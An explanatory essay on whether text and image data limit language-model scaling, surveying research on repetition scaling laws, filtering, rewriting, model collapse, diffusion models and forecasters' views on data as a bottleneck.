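U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the researchers estimated it at about 15. When R is small, each extra pass is worth nearly as much as new text. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and D′ approaches a ceiling of 16 times U:

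| Passes | Worth in new text | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the dataset | 1.9 |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 3.4 |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 times | 4.0 |

Epoch's forecast, which multiplies good text by 3 to 5 for repetition, uses about half of those four doublings.

The ceiling is too optimistic in one respect, because too many passes make a model worse. The model starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on other text rises. The formula can't represent this, since D′ never falls as passes increase. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) points out that Muennighoff and colleagues knew about the problem and fitted the formula without most of the runs where it occurred.

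Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty for memorisation to the usual scaling law. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count fully in the data term, but each extra pass adds a penalty proportional to N/U, the number of parameters per distinct token. P measures how strongly the training method tends to memorise. Even this version, with one new constant, fitted both their own results and those of Muennighoff and colleagues much better than the 2023 formula did.

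The best number of passes is the one at which the gain from another pass equals its cost. Setting the derivative of L with respect to R to zero gives

1 + R = [β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With a β of 0.37, doubling the size of the model cuts the best number of passes by about 40%. If the model and the dataset both grow tenfold, the best number of passes falls by nearly half. This suggests that results from small models could overstate how often a leading developer can repeat the web. However, the experiments stopped at 6 billion distinct tokens, and a more flexible version of the penalty fitted even better.

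Lovelace and colleagues also tested the advice that follows from each formula. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, they trained the model that each one recommended:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.3 |
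| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The larger model with fewer passes did better in this test and in two others that used less computation. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute that recommendation to a choice in how the earlier results were analysed.

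### Using more computation on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Their baseline was a standard method trained on 200 million tokens of web text, already using the best number of passes over the text and the best model size. The data savings they report are therefore in addition to those from repeating the text.

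The largest improvement came from stronger *weight decay*, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With it, models kept improving as they got larger, even at 140 times the compute-optimal size, whereas under the standard method a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their memorisation constant P by about 70%.

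Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text, with different random starting points, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters combined this way did better than the researchers estimated a single model of unlimited size would, possibly because each model picks up different useful patterns from the same text.

| Method | How they got the figure | Data saving | Doublings |
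|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | 2.09 times | 1.1 |
| One model of unlimited size | Extrapolated | 2.29 times | 1.2 |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters each | Trained | 3.75 times | 1.9 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | Extrapolated | 5.17 times | 2.4 |

A saving of 5.17 means the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. That is about 2.4 doublings, which take just under two years at the historical growth rate of training datasets.

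The researchers repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of over five times at every size. As data increased, the fitted curves for the different methods fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, so the researchers expect the saving to persist at larger scale. Applying this to Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would be a long extrapolation, because that is almost 10,000 times the size of their largest dataset.

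Saving data this way also takes much more computation. If the five models each made 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' rule for combined models implies, training them took about 11,000 times the computation of one compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens. The same multiple on 15 trillion tokens would come to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch expected the largest training run to reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, and at fourfold growth a year, runs would reach 7 × 10²⁹ in about 2030. Running the finished model need not take more computation, because Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on the output of eight models and kept 83% of the improvement.

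The researchers report a much larger saving of data in mathematics. Starting from Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, they continued training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Eight models trained this way averaged 40.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, slightly better than the 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They calculate a saving of 17.5 times, or 4.1 doublings. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used an earlier team's settings, and on 4 billion tokens the researchers' smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Tuning the comparison model similarly could have made the saving much smaller. All the models had also already been trained on Meta's very large dataset, so they needed far more than 4 billion tokens in total.

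### Diffusion models

Most language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict the next word. A *masked diffusion model* learns to fill in hidden tokens, like the masked models that did well in BabyLM. Each pass over the same text hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task every time.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to 100 passes for diffusion models, compared with about four for autoregressive models. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive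 models.

Putting those numbers into the formula gives ceilings of about 500 times the dataset for diffusion and 32 times for autoregressive models, or 9 and 5 doublings. The difference of four doublings doesn't measure how much data diffusion saves, because a diffusion model learns much less from its first pass. After one pass at the compute-optimal size, its loss was 10.65, against 7.07 for the autoregressive model, and it catches up only with much more computation. The researchers found that the computation needed to catch up grows as U^2.174, so ten times as much text takes about 150 times as much computation. Extended to 15 trillion tokens, their formula gives nearly 10³¹ operations, well over 100 times what Epoch expected for 2028. That extends the formula by five orders of magnitude in data, but it doesn't suggest that diffusion could get around a shortage of web text with little extra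 computation.

Later work casts doubt on the advantage itself. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced it with the usual weight decay, then raised the weight decay for both kinds of model:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

These results are for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million distinct tokens. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss, so the last row is best read as a tie. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly concluded that the benefit comes mainly from randomly dropping tokens, and that autoregressive models can match it with random dropping and weight decay.

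Prabhudesai and colleagues tried hiding tokens from autoregressive models and found no benefit, possibly because they used the usual weight decay throughout. Training on the same text in 16 different word orders did help, making an autoregressive model perform nearly as well as a diffusion model.

Hiding tokens seems to add a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each passage twice, once intact and once with some tokens hidden, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, or 0.4 doublings. The improvement in loss grew from 0.006 for their smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest, so hiding tokens may help more when a model is very large for its data.

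### The limit on larger models

Patel's argument that enormous models could not make up for scarce data rests on the factor (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which follows from the Chinchilla scaling law. A compute-optimal model minimises A/N^α + B/D^β while the product N × D stays fixed. At the minimum, a 1% increase in model size must lower the size penalty by as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises the data penalty. This gives

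α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties together are therefore (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the data penalty alone can be that large. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants in the original paper are rounded, and Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values in its source files. Rounding matters a lot for predictions of loss, but hardly at all here:

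| Constants | α | β | Largest data saving | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times | 3.1 |
| Original, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times | 3.1 |
| 2024 refit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times | 2.8 |

When α and β are equal, the limit is 1/β doublings. Patel's range for the gap between people and models starts at a thousandfold. A saving that large would need exponents of about 0.1, far below any of these estimates.

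The derivation assumes that size and data affect the loss separately, which recent experiments contradict. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects add up to. They put the sum of the penalties inside a bracket and raise it to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On Meta's own set of training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the loss of much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another set it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The limit on data savings keeps the same form under the new law, because minimising the bracket also minimises the loss and k cancels from both sides of the equation for D′. The limit's value changes only because the fitted values of α and β are different.

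Xu and colleagues found the same kind of interaction when text is scarce and repeated. Having less text hurt larger models more, while the Chinchilla law predicts the same effect at every size. Very large models may therefore get less out of a small dataset than the derivation implies.

The constants describe the training methods used to fit them, so they don't limit what a new method could do. A method that halved B would cut the data needed by a factor of 6.7, nearly as much as unlimited parameters would. Raising β could help even more. A method with a β of 0.5 that was no better than today's at a billion tokens would need 13 times less data at 15 trillion tokens, and its advantage would keep growing. So far, Kim and colleagues' methods seem to have had the same effect as lowering B, which is why they reduce the data needed by a factor of about five whatever the size of the dataset.

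### Choosing better text

Developers choose text mainly by filtering web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) tested whether filtered pages alone could replace the mixtures of books, papers and web text that were standard at the time. The researchers removed duplicates, spam and badly extracted text from Common Crawl. This eliminated nearly 90% of the documents but left about 5 trillion tokens. Models trained on the filtered text outperformed models trained on The Pile, a mixture of curated sources.

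Filters can also select pages by how useful they are for learning. *When Less is More* (Marion, Üstün and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score each document by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model. Very predictable documents are often repetitive and very unpredictable ones are often garbled, so the study tested keeping different parts of the range. Keeping the middle worked best, and training on as little as 30% of the original dataset gave better results than training on all of it, which reduces the distinct text needed by 1.7 doublings.

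*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters on a larger scale, starting from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling a collection of instructions with answers and a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. It kept the highest-scoring tenth of the documents left after earlier cleaning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after 15 trillion. The filtered data gave almost the same score with 5.8 times fewer tokens, or 2.5 doublings. However, the two models differed in other ways, and MMLU favours the kind of explanatory text that the filter selects.

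This saving does little to relieve a shortage of web text. The final dataset had about 4 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool, and some of the rest was duplicate text. Filtering lets a developer reach a given score by training on fewer tokens, but it uses up the raw supply faster than training on everything would. The 2.5 doublings can't be added to the stock of text the way a doubling from repetition can.

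### Choosing better images

Adding images of a different kind can make a model worse. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained versions of CLIP on captioned images from six sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and a stock photo agency. They measured robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy holds up when the test pictures change in style or origin. Robustness varied greatly between sources, and no source was best for every kind of change. Mixing sources gave robustness between that of the individual sources, because the weaker ones diluted the best.

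In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether careful data selection could change the shape of the scaling law. In their mathematical model, error falls exponentially with the number of examples if a developer always keeps the most informative ones, which is much faster than the usual power law. A developer with plenty of data should keep the hard examples, because the easy ones are redundant. When data is scarce, it's better to keep the easy ones, since the model hasn't yet learned the basics. On ImageNet, the researchers could discard about 20% of the photographs without losing accuracy. That is equivalent to only 0.3 doublings of data, but ImageNet was already curated and had much less waste than the web.

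Web images allow larger savings. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) held the model and the computation fixed and let researchers compete to choose the best subset of 12.8 billion captioned images. The organisers' best subset had 1.4 billion. A model that saw each of those images about nine times reached 79.2% on ImageNet without any labelled examples. This was 3.7 points above OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size and better than a model that saw the whole pool once. The saving in distinct images is therefore at least 3.2 doublings.

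The largest experiment found the same result for common tasks and the opposite for others. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on Google's WebLI-100B with training on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion images. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion images, or 3.3 doublings, made little difference on standard tests such as ImageNet, which consist mostly of pictures from Western countries. It helped considerably more on tests with household objects from around the world and on languages that are rare on the web.

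The same researchers found that a common quality filter reduced this cultural diversity, even in a dataset chosen to improve performance on standard tests. The filter uses a model trained mostly on Western examples to score how well a picture matches its caption. Udandarao and colleagues' work on rare objects helps explain both results. Ten billion images already contain a huge number of dogs, and another 90 billion mainly add things that were scarce before. Whether 100 billion images are worth collecting depends on whether the target includes those things.

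### When strict filtering backfires

A developer who trains only on the best tenth of the web runs out of new data ten times sooner than one who uses all of it. With a large training budget, they must then repeat the data, which loses value each time. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on subsets of DataComp's images that differed in quality, and fitted a law in which each subset starts with its own value and loses some of it with each repeat. Strict filters did best in short training runs, but looser filters overtook them in longer runs, and one strict filter eventually did worse than no filter.

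The 2023 repetition formula shows how this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a token from the best tenth of the web is worth two average tokens, and that R* is 15 for both:

| Tokens processed, as a multiple of the whole web | Value of training on the best tenth | Value of training on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.8 |

The filtered data is twice as good as the unfiltered data for the smallest run but less than half as good for the largest. The crossover would come at a larger run size if good tokens were more valuable.

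This limits how useful small filtering experiments are to a leading laboratory. A filter that performs best at 100 billion tokens may keep too little text for a run of 30 trillion. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating the best text a few times and using weaker text once, but strict filtering still helps less as computation grows relative to the web.

### Rewriting text

Another way to avoid simply repeating good text is to have a language model rewrite it. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used an existing model to rewrite web pages in several styles, such as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers, then trained new models on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. Training was about three times faster for the same result, which is 1.6 fewer doublings in tokens processed.

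Training on rewritten versions of a text can also work better than repeating the original. In *Kimi K2*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI (2025) compared ten passes through a text with one pass through each of ten rewritten versions. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, was 23.8% with the repeated original and 28.9% with the rewritten versions. The number of training tokens was about the same, so the improvement must come from the varied wording.

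The proportion of rewritten text matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. With large datasets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster (2.3 to 3.3 doublings). Textbook-style text written by a model did worse on its own, especially with small datasets. Larger models did not necessarily produce better training text.

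*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) puts repetition and paraphrasing in one scaling law, which separates cases where training is limited by computation, by original text, or by model size. Paraphrasing can relieve a shortage of text, but it cannot help much when computation or model size is the limit.

These figures probably overstate how much can be learned from a fixed supply of human text. The rewriting model has usually already been trained on trillions of tokens, and some of that information gets into the new versions. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with only 200 million tokens. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on them, had it generate text, and trained a second model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The second model did much better than the first, and about as well as they predicted for a single model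 of unlimited size. Based on their estimate for that model, this is equivalent to about 1.2 doublings over the standard method. The process added no new information about the world, so the gain must come from learning more effectively from the same text.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also ruin a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Each model failed to reproduce some of the rare patterns in its training data, so the next model's data lacked them, and errors built up. By the ninth generation, the model's output for a prompt about medieval architecture was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

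Even in this experiment, performance declined only slightly when 10% of the original human text stayed in the mixture at every generation.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing all the old data is what causes the collapse. In a simple statistical model, fitting a line to data, replacing the data each time makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's output joins the earlier data instead, the newest data is a shrinking share of the whole. The error it adds falls as 1/n², where n is the generation, and the total can never exceed

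1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation. The researchers saw the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

Kim and colleagues note that the comparison did not match computation or the amount of data, since keeping all the data also means training on more of it. The result shows that errors need not build up without limit, but it does not show that adding generated text is better than leaving it out.

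The web is closer to the case where data accumulates, because old human-written pages remain in archives as AI-written pages are added. A developer who keeps those archives is unlikely to see a collapse like the one in the first experiment. A slower decline is still possible if AI text becomes a large share of new pages and developers can't filter it out, particularly for rare subjects and languages with few human-written pages.

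Checking generated data before using it is a stronger protection. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, a separate program called the verifier identifies the successful ones, and the model learns from those. The verifier adds information that was not in the model's own output, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

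This only works if the model succeeds at least occasionally, so developers first need examples from human experts in each field. Patel thinks that such data, rather than more efficient learning, explains most recent progress. His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can collect training examples from a rival's public service but cannot copy its training methods that way. The short delay fits his view but isn't strong evidence for it, because methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

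## What forecasters say is the binding constraint

Patel argues in an essay that most of AI's recent progress came from data, while other forecasters credit computing power or research ideas. They disagree about which input is *binding*, meaning the one whose increase would speed up progress most, and an input can be scarce without being binding. Villalobos and colleagues suggested in 2022 that data might replace computation as the main limit once datasets matched the stock of available data. But they cautioned that their model left out synthetic data and gains in data efficiency, either of which could prevent this.

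The corrected Chinchilla formula offers a simple test. Doubling a model's parameters costs as much as doubling its training tokens, because either one doubles the computation. The binding input is the one that lowers the loss more:

| Model | Fall in loss from doubling parameters | Fall in loss from doubling data |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017 | 0.007 |

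By this test, Gopher would have gained more from extra data, and Llama 3 from extra parameters. But the formula predicts only the loss, so a developer can't use it to work out whether another trillion tokens of web pages would improve a model's programming as much as a few thousand worked examples from programmers.

### The amount of text

*chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, was an early argument that text was running out. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the post relied on the original, badly fitted constants. With those constants, Chinchilla's penalty for limited data was about twice its penalty for limited size, so it looked short of text even though it had more than four times Gopher's data. With the corrected constants, the penalties are nearly equal. This weakens the claim that models were already short of text, but growth in computation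 still increases the need for text.

OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". He reasoned that computing power keeps growing while data doesn't, "because we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. Elon Musk went further in a 2025 livestream, where he claimed that developers had used up essentially all human knowledge for training during the previous year, according to TRT World.

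Musk's claim doesn't fit the disclosed figures. The largest training dataset that any developer disclosed in 2024 was Alibaba's, at 18 trillion tokens, about a seventeenth of the effective stock. Sutskever's point about growth rates is much stronger, since the web grows by at most 10% a year while the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

Web data has also become harder to access. Nature reported in December 2024 that site owners had restricted crawlers' access to 20–33% of the tokens in the best and most-used web sources, up from less than 3% a year earlier. Shayne Longpre, who led the audit, strongly suspected that the shortage was already starting to have an effect. Villalobos told Nature that he didn't think anyone at the large companies was panicking. Longpre's figures are consistent with that view, because losing a third of the best text sets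 dataset growth back by about 0.6 doublings, or less than six months at the historical rate.

Sutskever has since shifted his emphasis from data to ideas. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that data is still "very clearly finite", but he now sees a shortage of ideas. In his account, researchers experimented freely from 2012 to 2020, then spent five years scaling up one approach. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also said, based on posts on Twitter, that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of training on existing data. On this view, the web's limits matter mainly because they end an easy and predictable way to make progress.

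### Quality and coverage

Patel thinks the shortage is in examples of particular tasks. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, companies that recruit experts to produce training data. The companies want people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write up market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking criteria and explanations of their reasoning.

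If he is right, another trillion tokens of ordinary web text would add little, and progress would depend on how many tasks developers can cover. His clearest example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but even with the millions of hours of demonstrations developers have collected, their robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. He also estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for self-driving cars as a teenager has had, even counting everything the teenager has seen in 16 years.

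Sutskever agrees that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first. He hears that AI companies all have teams building *training environments*, which are sets of tasks a program can grade. Those teams may take ideas from public tests, which could explain why models score so well on tests and then make basic mistakes at work.

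Sutskever and Patel disagree about what to do about models learning less efficiently from data than people do. Patel thinks developers can earn a great deal without matching human data efficiency, because one expensive training run can serve billions of sessions, and many white-collar tasks are common enough to justify the cost. Sutskever wants a better learning method. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he suspects that people learn better than models do.

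Computation produces much of the data Patel describes, which is the best reply to his argument. A developer with more chips can get more training examples from the same expert-written problems. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats data as important mainly because it lets developers use more computation. To separate the effects of data and computation, an experiment would need to increase the number of attempts while holding the number of expert problems fixed, then increase the number of problems while holding attempts fixed.

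### Shortages that developers can work around

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch expected a shortage of text but not a long halt in progress. They named synthetic data, other media and better data efficiency as the likely solutions. They reasoned that developers would spend far more on all three once data became scarce relative to computation, and would probably succeed. This argument from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show which method would work.

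A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, compared data with three other limits. It estimated the largest training run that each would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Operations in the largest training run |
|---|---|
| Electrical power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

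Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. Compute-optimal training at that scale needs about 820 trillion tokens (√(20 × 2 × 10²⁹ / 6)), nearly three times the effective stock of text, which is 300 trillion tokens. That stock would support a run of only 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. With text alone, data would therefore be the first limit unless available power were near the bottom of its estimated range.

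The ranking therefore depends on stretching the supply of data. If developers trained on the good text ten times instead of about four, the 2023 repetition formula would raise the stock to about 630 trillion tokens, which still isn't enough. Later experiments also showed that larger models tolerate fewer passes. Epoch AI also counts roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video at 22 tokens each, which adds some 400 trillion tokens, but it acknowledges that there is little research on whether images improve a model's use of language.

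The top of the data range relies on generous assumptions throughout. Epoch AI illustrates it with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. It then assumes that the total doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80%, and that developers make ten passes:

6,000 trillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24,000 trillion tokens

The same analysis projects that web text will grow by only 50% by 2030. Applying that rate to all the data, and counting ten passes over the dataset as 7.8 times its size, gives 14,000 trillion tokens. The total is still very large, mostly because it starts from four times the central estimate of text and counts 100 tokens for every image.

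Epoch AI left synthetic data out of these ranges but estimated its cost. Suppose a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, writes the training data for a successor that gets ten times the computation. Compute-optimal training makes both the successor and its dataset √10 times as large, so training takes

6 × √10 N × √10 D = 60ND operations

Epoch AI assumes that step-by-step reasoning makes each generated token ten times as expensive and raises its quality to the successor's level. Writing the dataset then takes

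2N × 10 × √10 D ≈ 63ND operations

Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the computation needed for training. If the computation available grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of six months, so developers would face a modest shortage of computation instead of a shortage of data. Epoch AI calls the estimate very speculative. DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, as to train the network. But the rules of Go determine who won, and few kinds of writing can be checked as reliably.

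In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel wrote that almost all the laboratory researchers he spoke to expected to get self-play working, meaning that a model would generate and judge its own training examples. They wouldn't give details, and Patel thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave him much the same answer. Without details, their confidence is weak evidence, although results from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code have since supported some of it.

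In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei gave a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within the following two years. A data shortage is only one possible cause, so his estimate implies at most a 25% chance of a stall for that reason. In February 2026, he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

Epoch AI's position has become somewhat more optimistic. In 2025, it expected that human-written text might run out by 2030 but data as a whole wouldn't. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the computation of those in 2025. Under compute-optimal training, that means 32 times the data, or over 1,100 trillion tokens starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion. Epoch thought finding that much data might be challenging, but it didn't include data among the most credible reasons for progress to slow.

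### Human-scale data in forecasts of human-level AI

Some forecasts of when AI will reach human level start from the brain, and their dates depend heavily on which data target they use. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses two kinds of target. Its lifetime anchor assumes that training takes about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood. This is an intake target expressed in computation, because the machine is assumed to learn as much as a child from a similar amount of experience. The report's neural network anchors instead start with a model comparable to the brain and use a scaling law to estimate how much data it needs, which increases with the model's size.

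A rough calculation shows how far apart these approaches are. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each counts as one parameter, the formula 6ND gives:

| Data target for a model with 100 trillion parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Intake: words by age 18 | 263 million | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Intake: sight, at 30 tokens a second | 11 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
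| Performance: 20 tokens per parameter | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |

The targets in the first two rows need less computation than GPT-4 did, so by the intake target, the inputs for human-level AI were available by 2023. The target in the last row needs six times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 and almost seven times the effective stock of text. The first and last rows are nearly 23 doublings apart, or about 11 years if computation grows fourfold a year. No known method produces adult abilities from as few words as a child gets, so the lifetime anchor's date is best treated as conditional on someone finding one.

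Some forecasters use an informal rule that a successful network's capacity, in bits, is similar to the total data it takes in. They estimate an adult brain's capacity at about 10¹⁵ bits and its input from the retina at 10¹⁶ bits by age 30. For Chinchilla, the figures are 2 × 10¹² and 10¹³. The rule's fit for people depends on measuring input at the optic nerve. At the input layer of the visual cortex, 30 years of waking sight amount to only about 6 × 10¹² bits, about 160 times less than the brain's estimated capacity. Llama 3 70B does not fit the rule either, because it is the same size as Chinchilla but processed more than ten times as much text. The rule seems to describe compute-optimal training rather than learning in general.

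Epoch AI built a timeline model in 2023 around a performance target. The target is a model whose scientific writing a judge can't tell from an expert's without reading a great deal of it. In the scaling law, the excess loss L − E measures the average evidence per token that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge who wants odds of 9 to 1, chosen here for illustration, needs ln 9 / (L − E) tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that a human judge needs 53 times as many:

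tokens a human judge needs = 53 × ln 9 / (L − E)

Epoch AI's range for this number is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The geometric mean, about 21,000, requires an excess loss of 0.0055. Compute-optimal training would need 2.1 × 10¹⁸ tokens to reach that loss with the original Chinchilla constants, but 1.25 × 10¹⁶, about 170 times fewer, with the corrected ones. Refitting the curve can change the estimate this much because the performance target is so far beyond the experiments.

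Even the lower figure is 42 times the effective stock of text, which would take about 39 years, or 5.4 doublings, to reach it at 10% annual growth. The model combines the computation required, progress in algorithms, investment, and the price and performance of chips, but it has no component for the supply of data. With its default settings, it gives a 57% chance by 2030 of AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

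Epoch AI says this result isn't its overall view. It also treats the requirement as an upper limit, because developers may find a method that needs less computation than imitating human writing. Still, adding a limit on data would push the forecast dates later unless better algorithms reduced the need for data about as quickly as they reduced the need for computation.

### What developers and governments pay for

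Villalobos and colleagues expected leading laboratories to spend more on data than on computation if data became the bottleneck. In 2024, the laboratories spent far more on computation. By mid-2026, according to Patel, companies selling expert data and training environments were earning billions of dollars a year and would soon earn tens of billions. For comparison, Patel cited public estimates from 2025 that a company like OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Data has become a major expense, but these figures don't show that laboratories now spend more on it than on computation.

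The test can also be misleading. If nobody has more good web text to sell, spending on it will stay low even if developers badly want more. Computation used to generate training examples could also count as spending on data. Sutskever has heard that laboratories now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for the initial training on text. If that's true, and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning count as data, the reversal may already have happened.

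Purchases of old books suggest that developers want text free of AI-generated material. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese article, reports, citing the news site 404 Media, that AI companies buy used books through a data broker, ISBNdb, in orders of 1,000 to 1 million. One bookseller's weekly sales rose about fivefold. The buyers show no preference for subject and accept high prices. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 can't contain AI-generated text.

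The same article says Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year on millions of books, cut off their spines, scanned the pages and sent the remains for recycling. A US judge ruled in 2025 that this was fair use but that downloading pirated books was not, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.

Two million books of 100,000 words each contain 250 billion tokens, less than 1% of Qwen3's training data, so buying books adds little to the total amount of text. The buyers more likely wanted clean, edited prose than text to fill particular gaps, since they were indifferent to subject. Books are also cheap. Buyers paid tens of millions of dollars for millions of them, or very roughly $10 each, so a trillion tokens would cost around $80 million before scanning.

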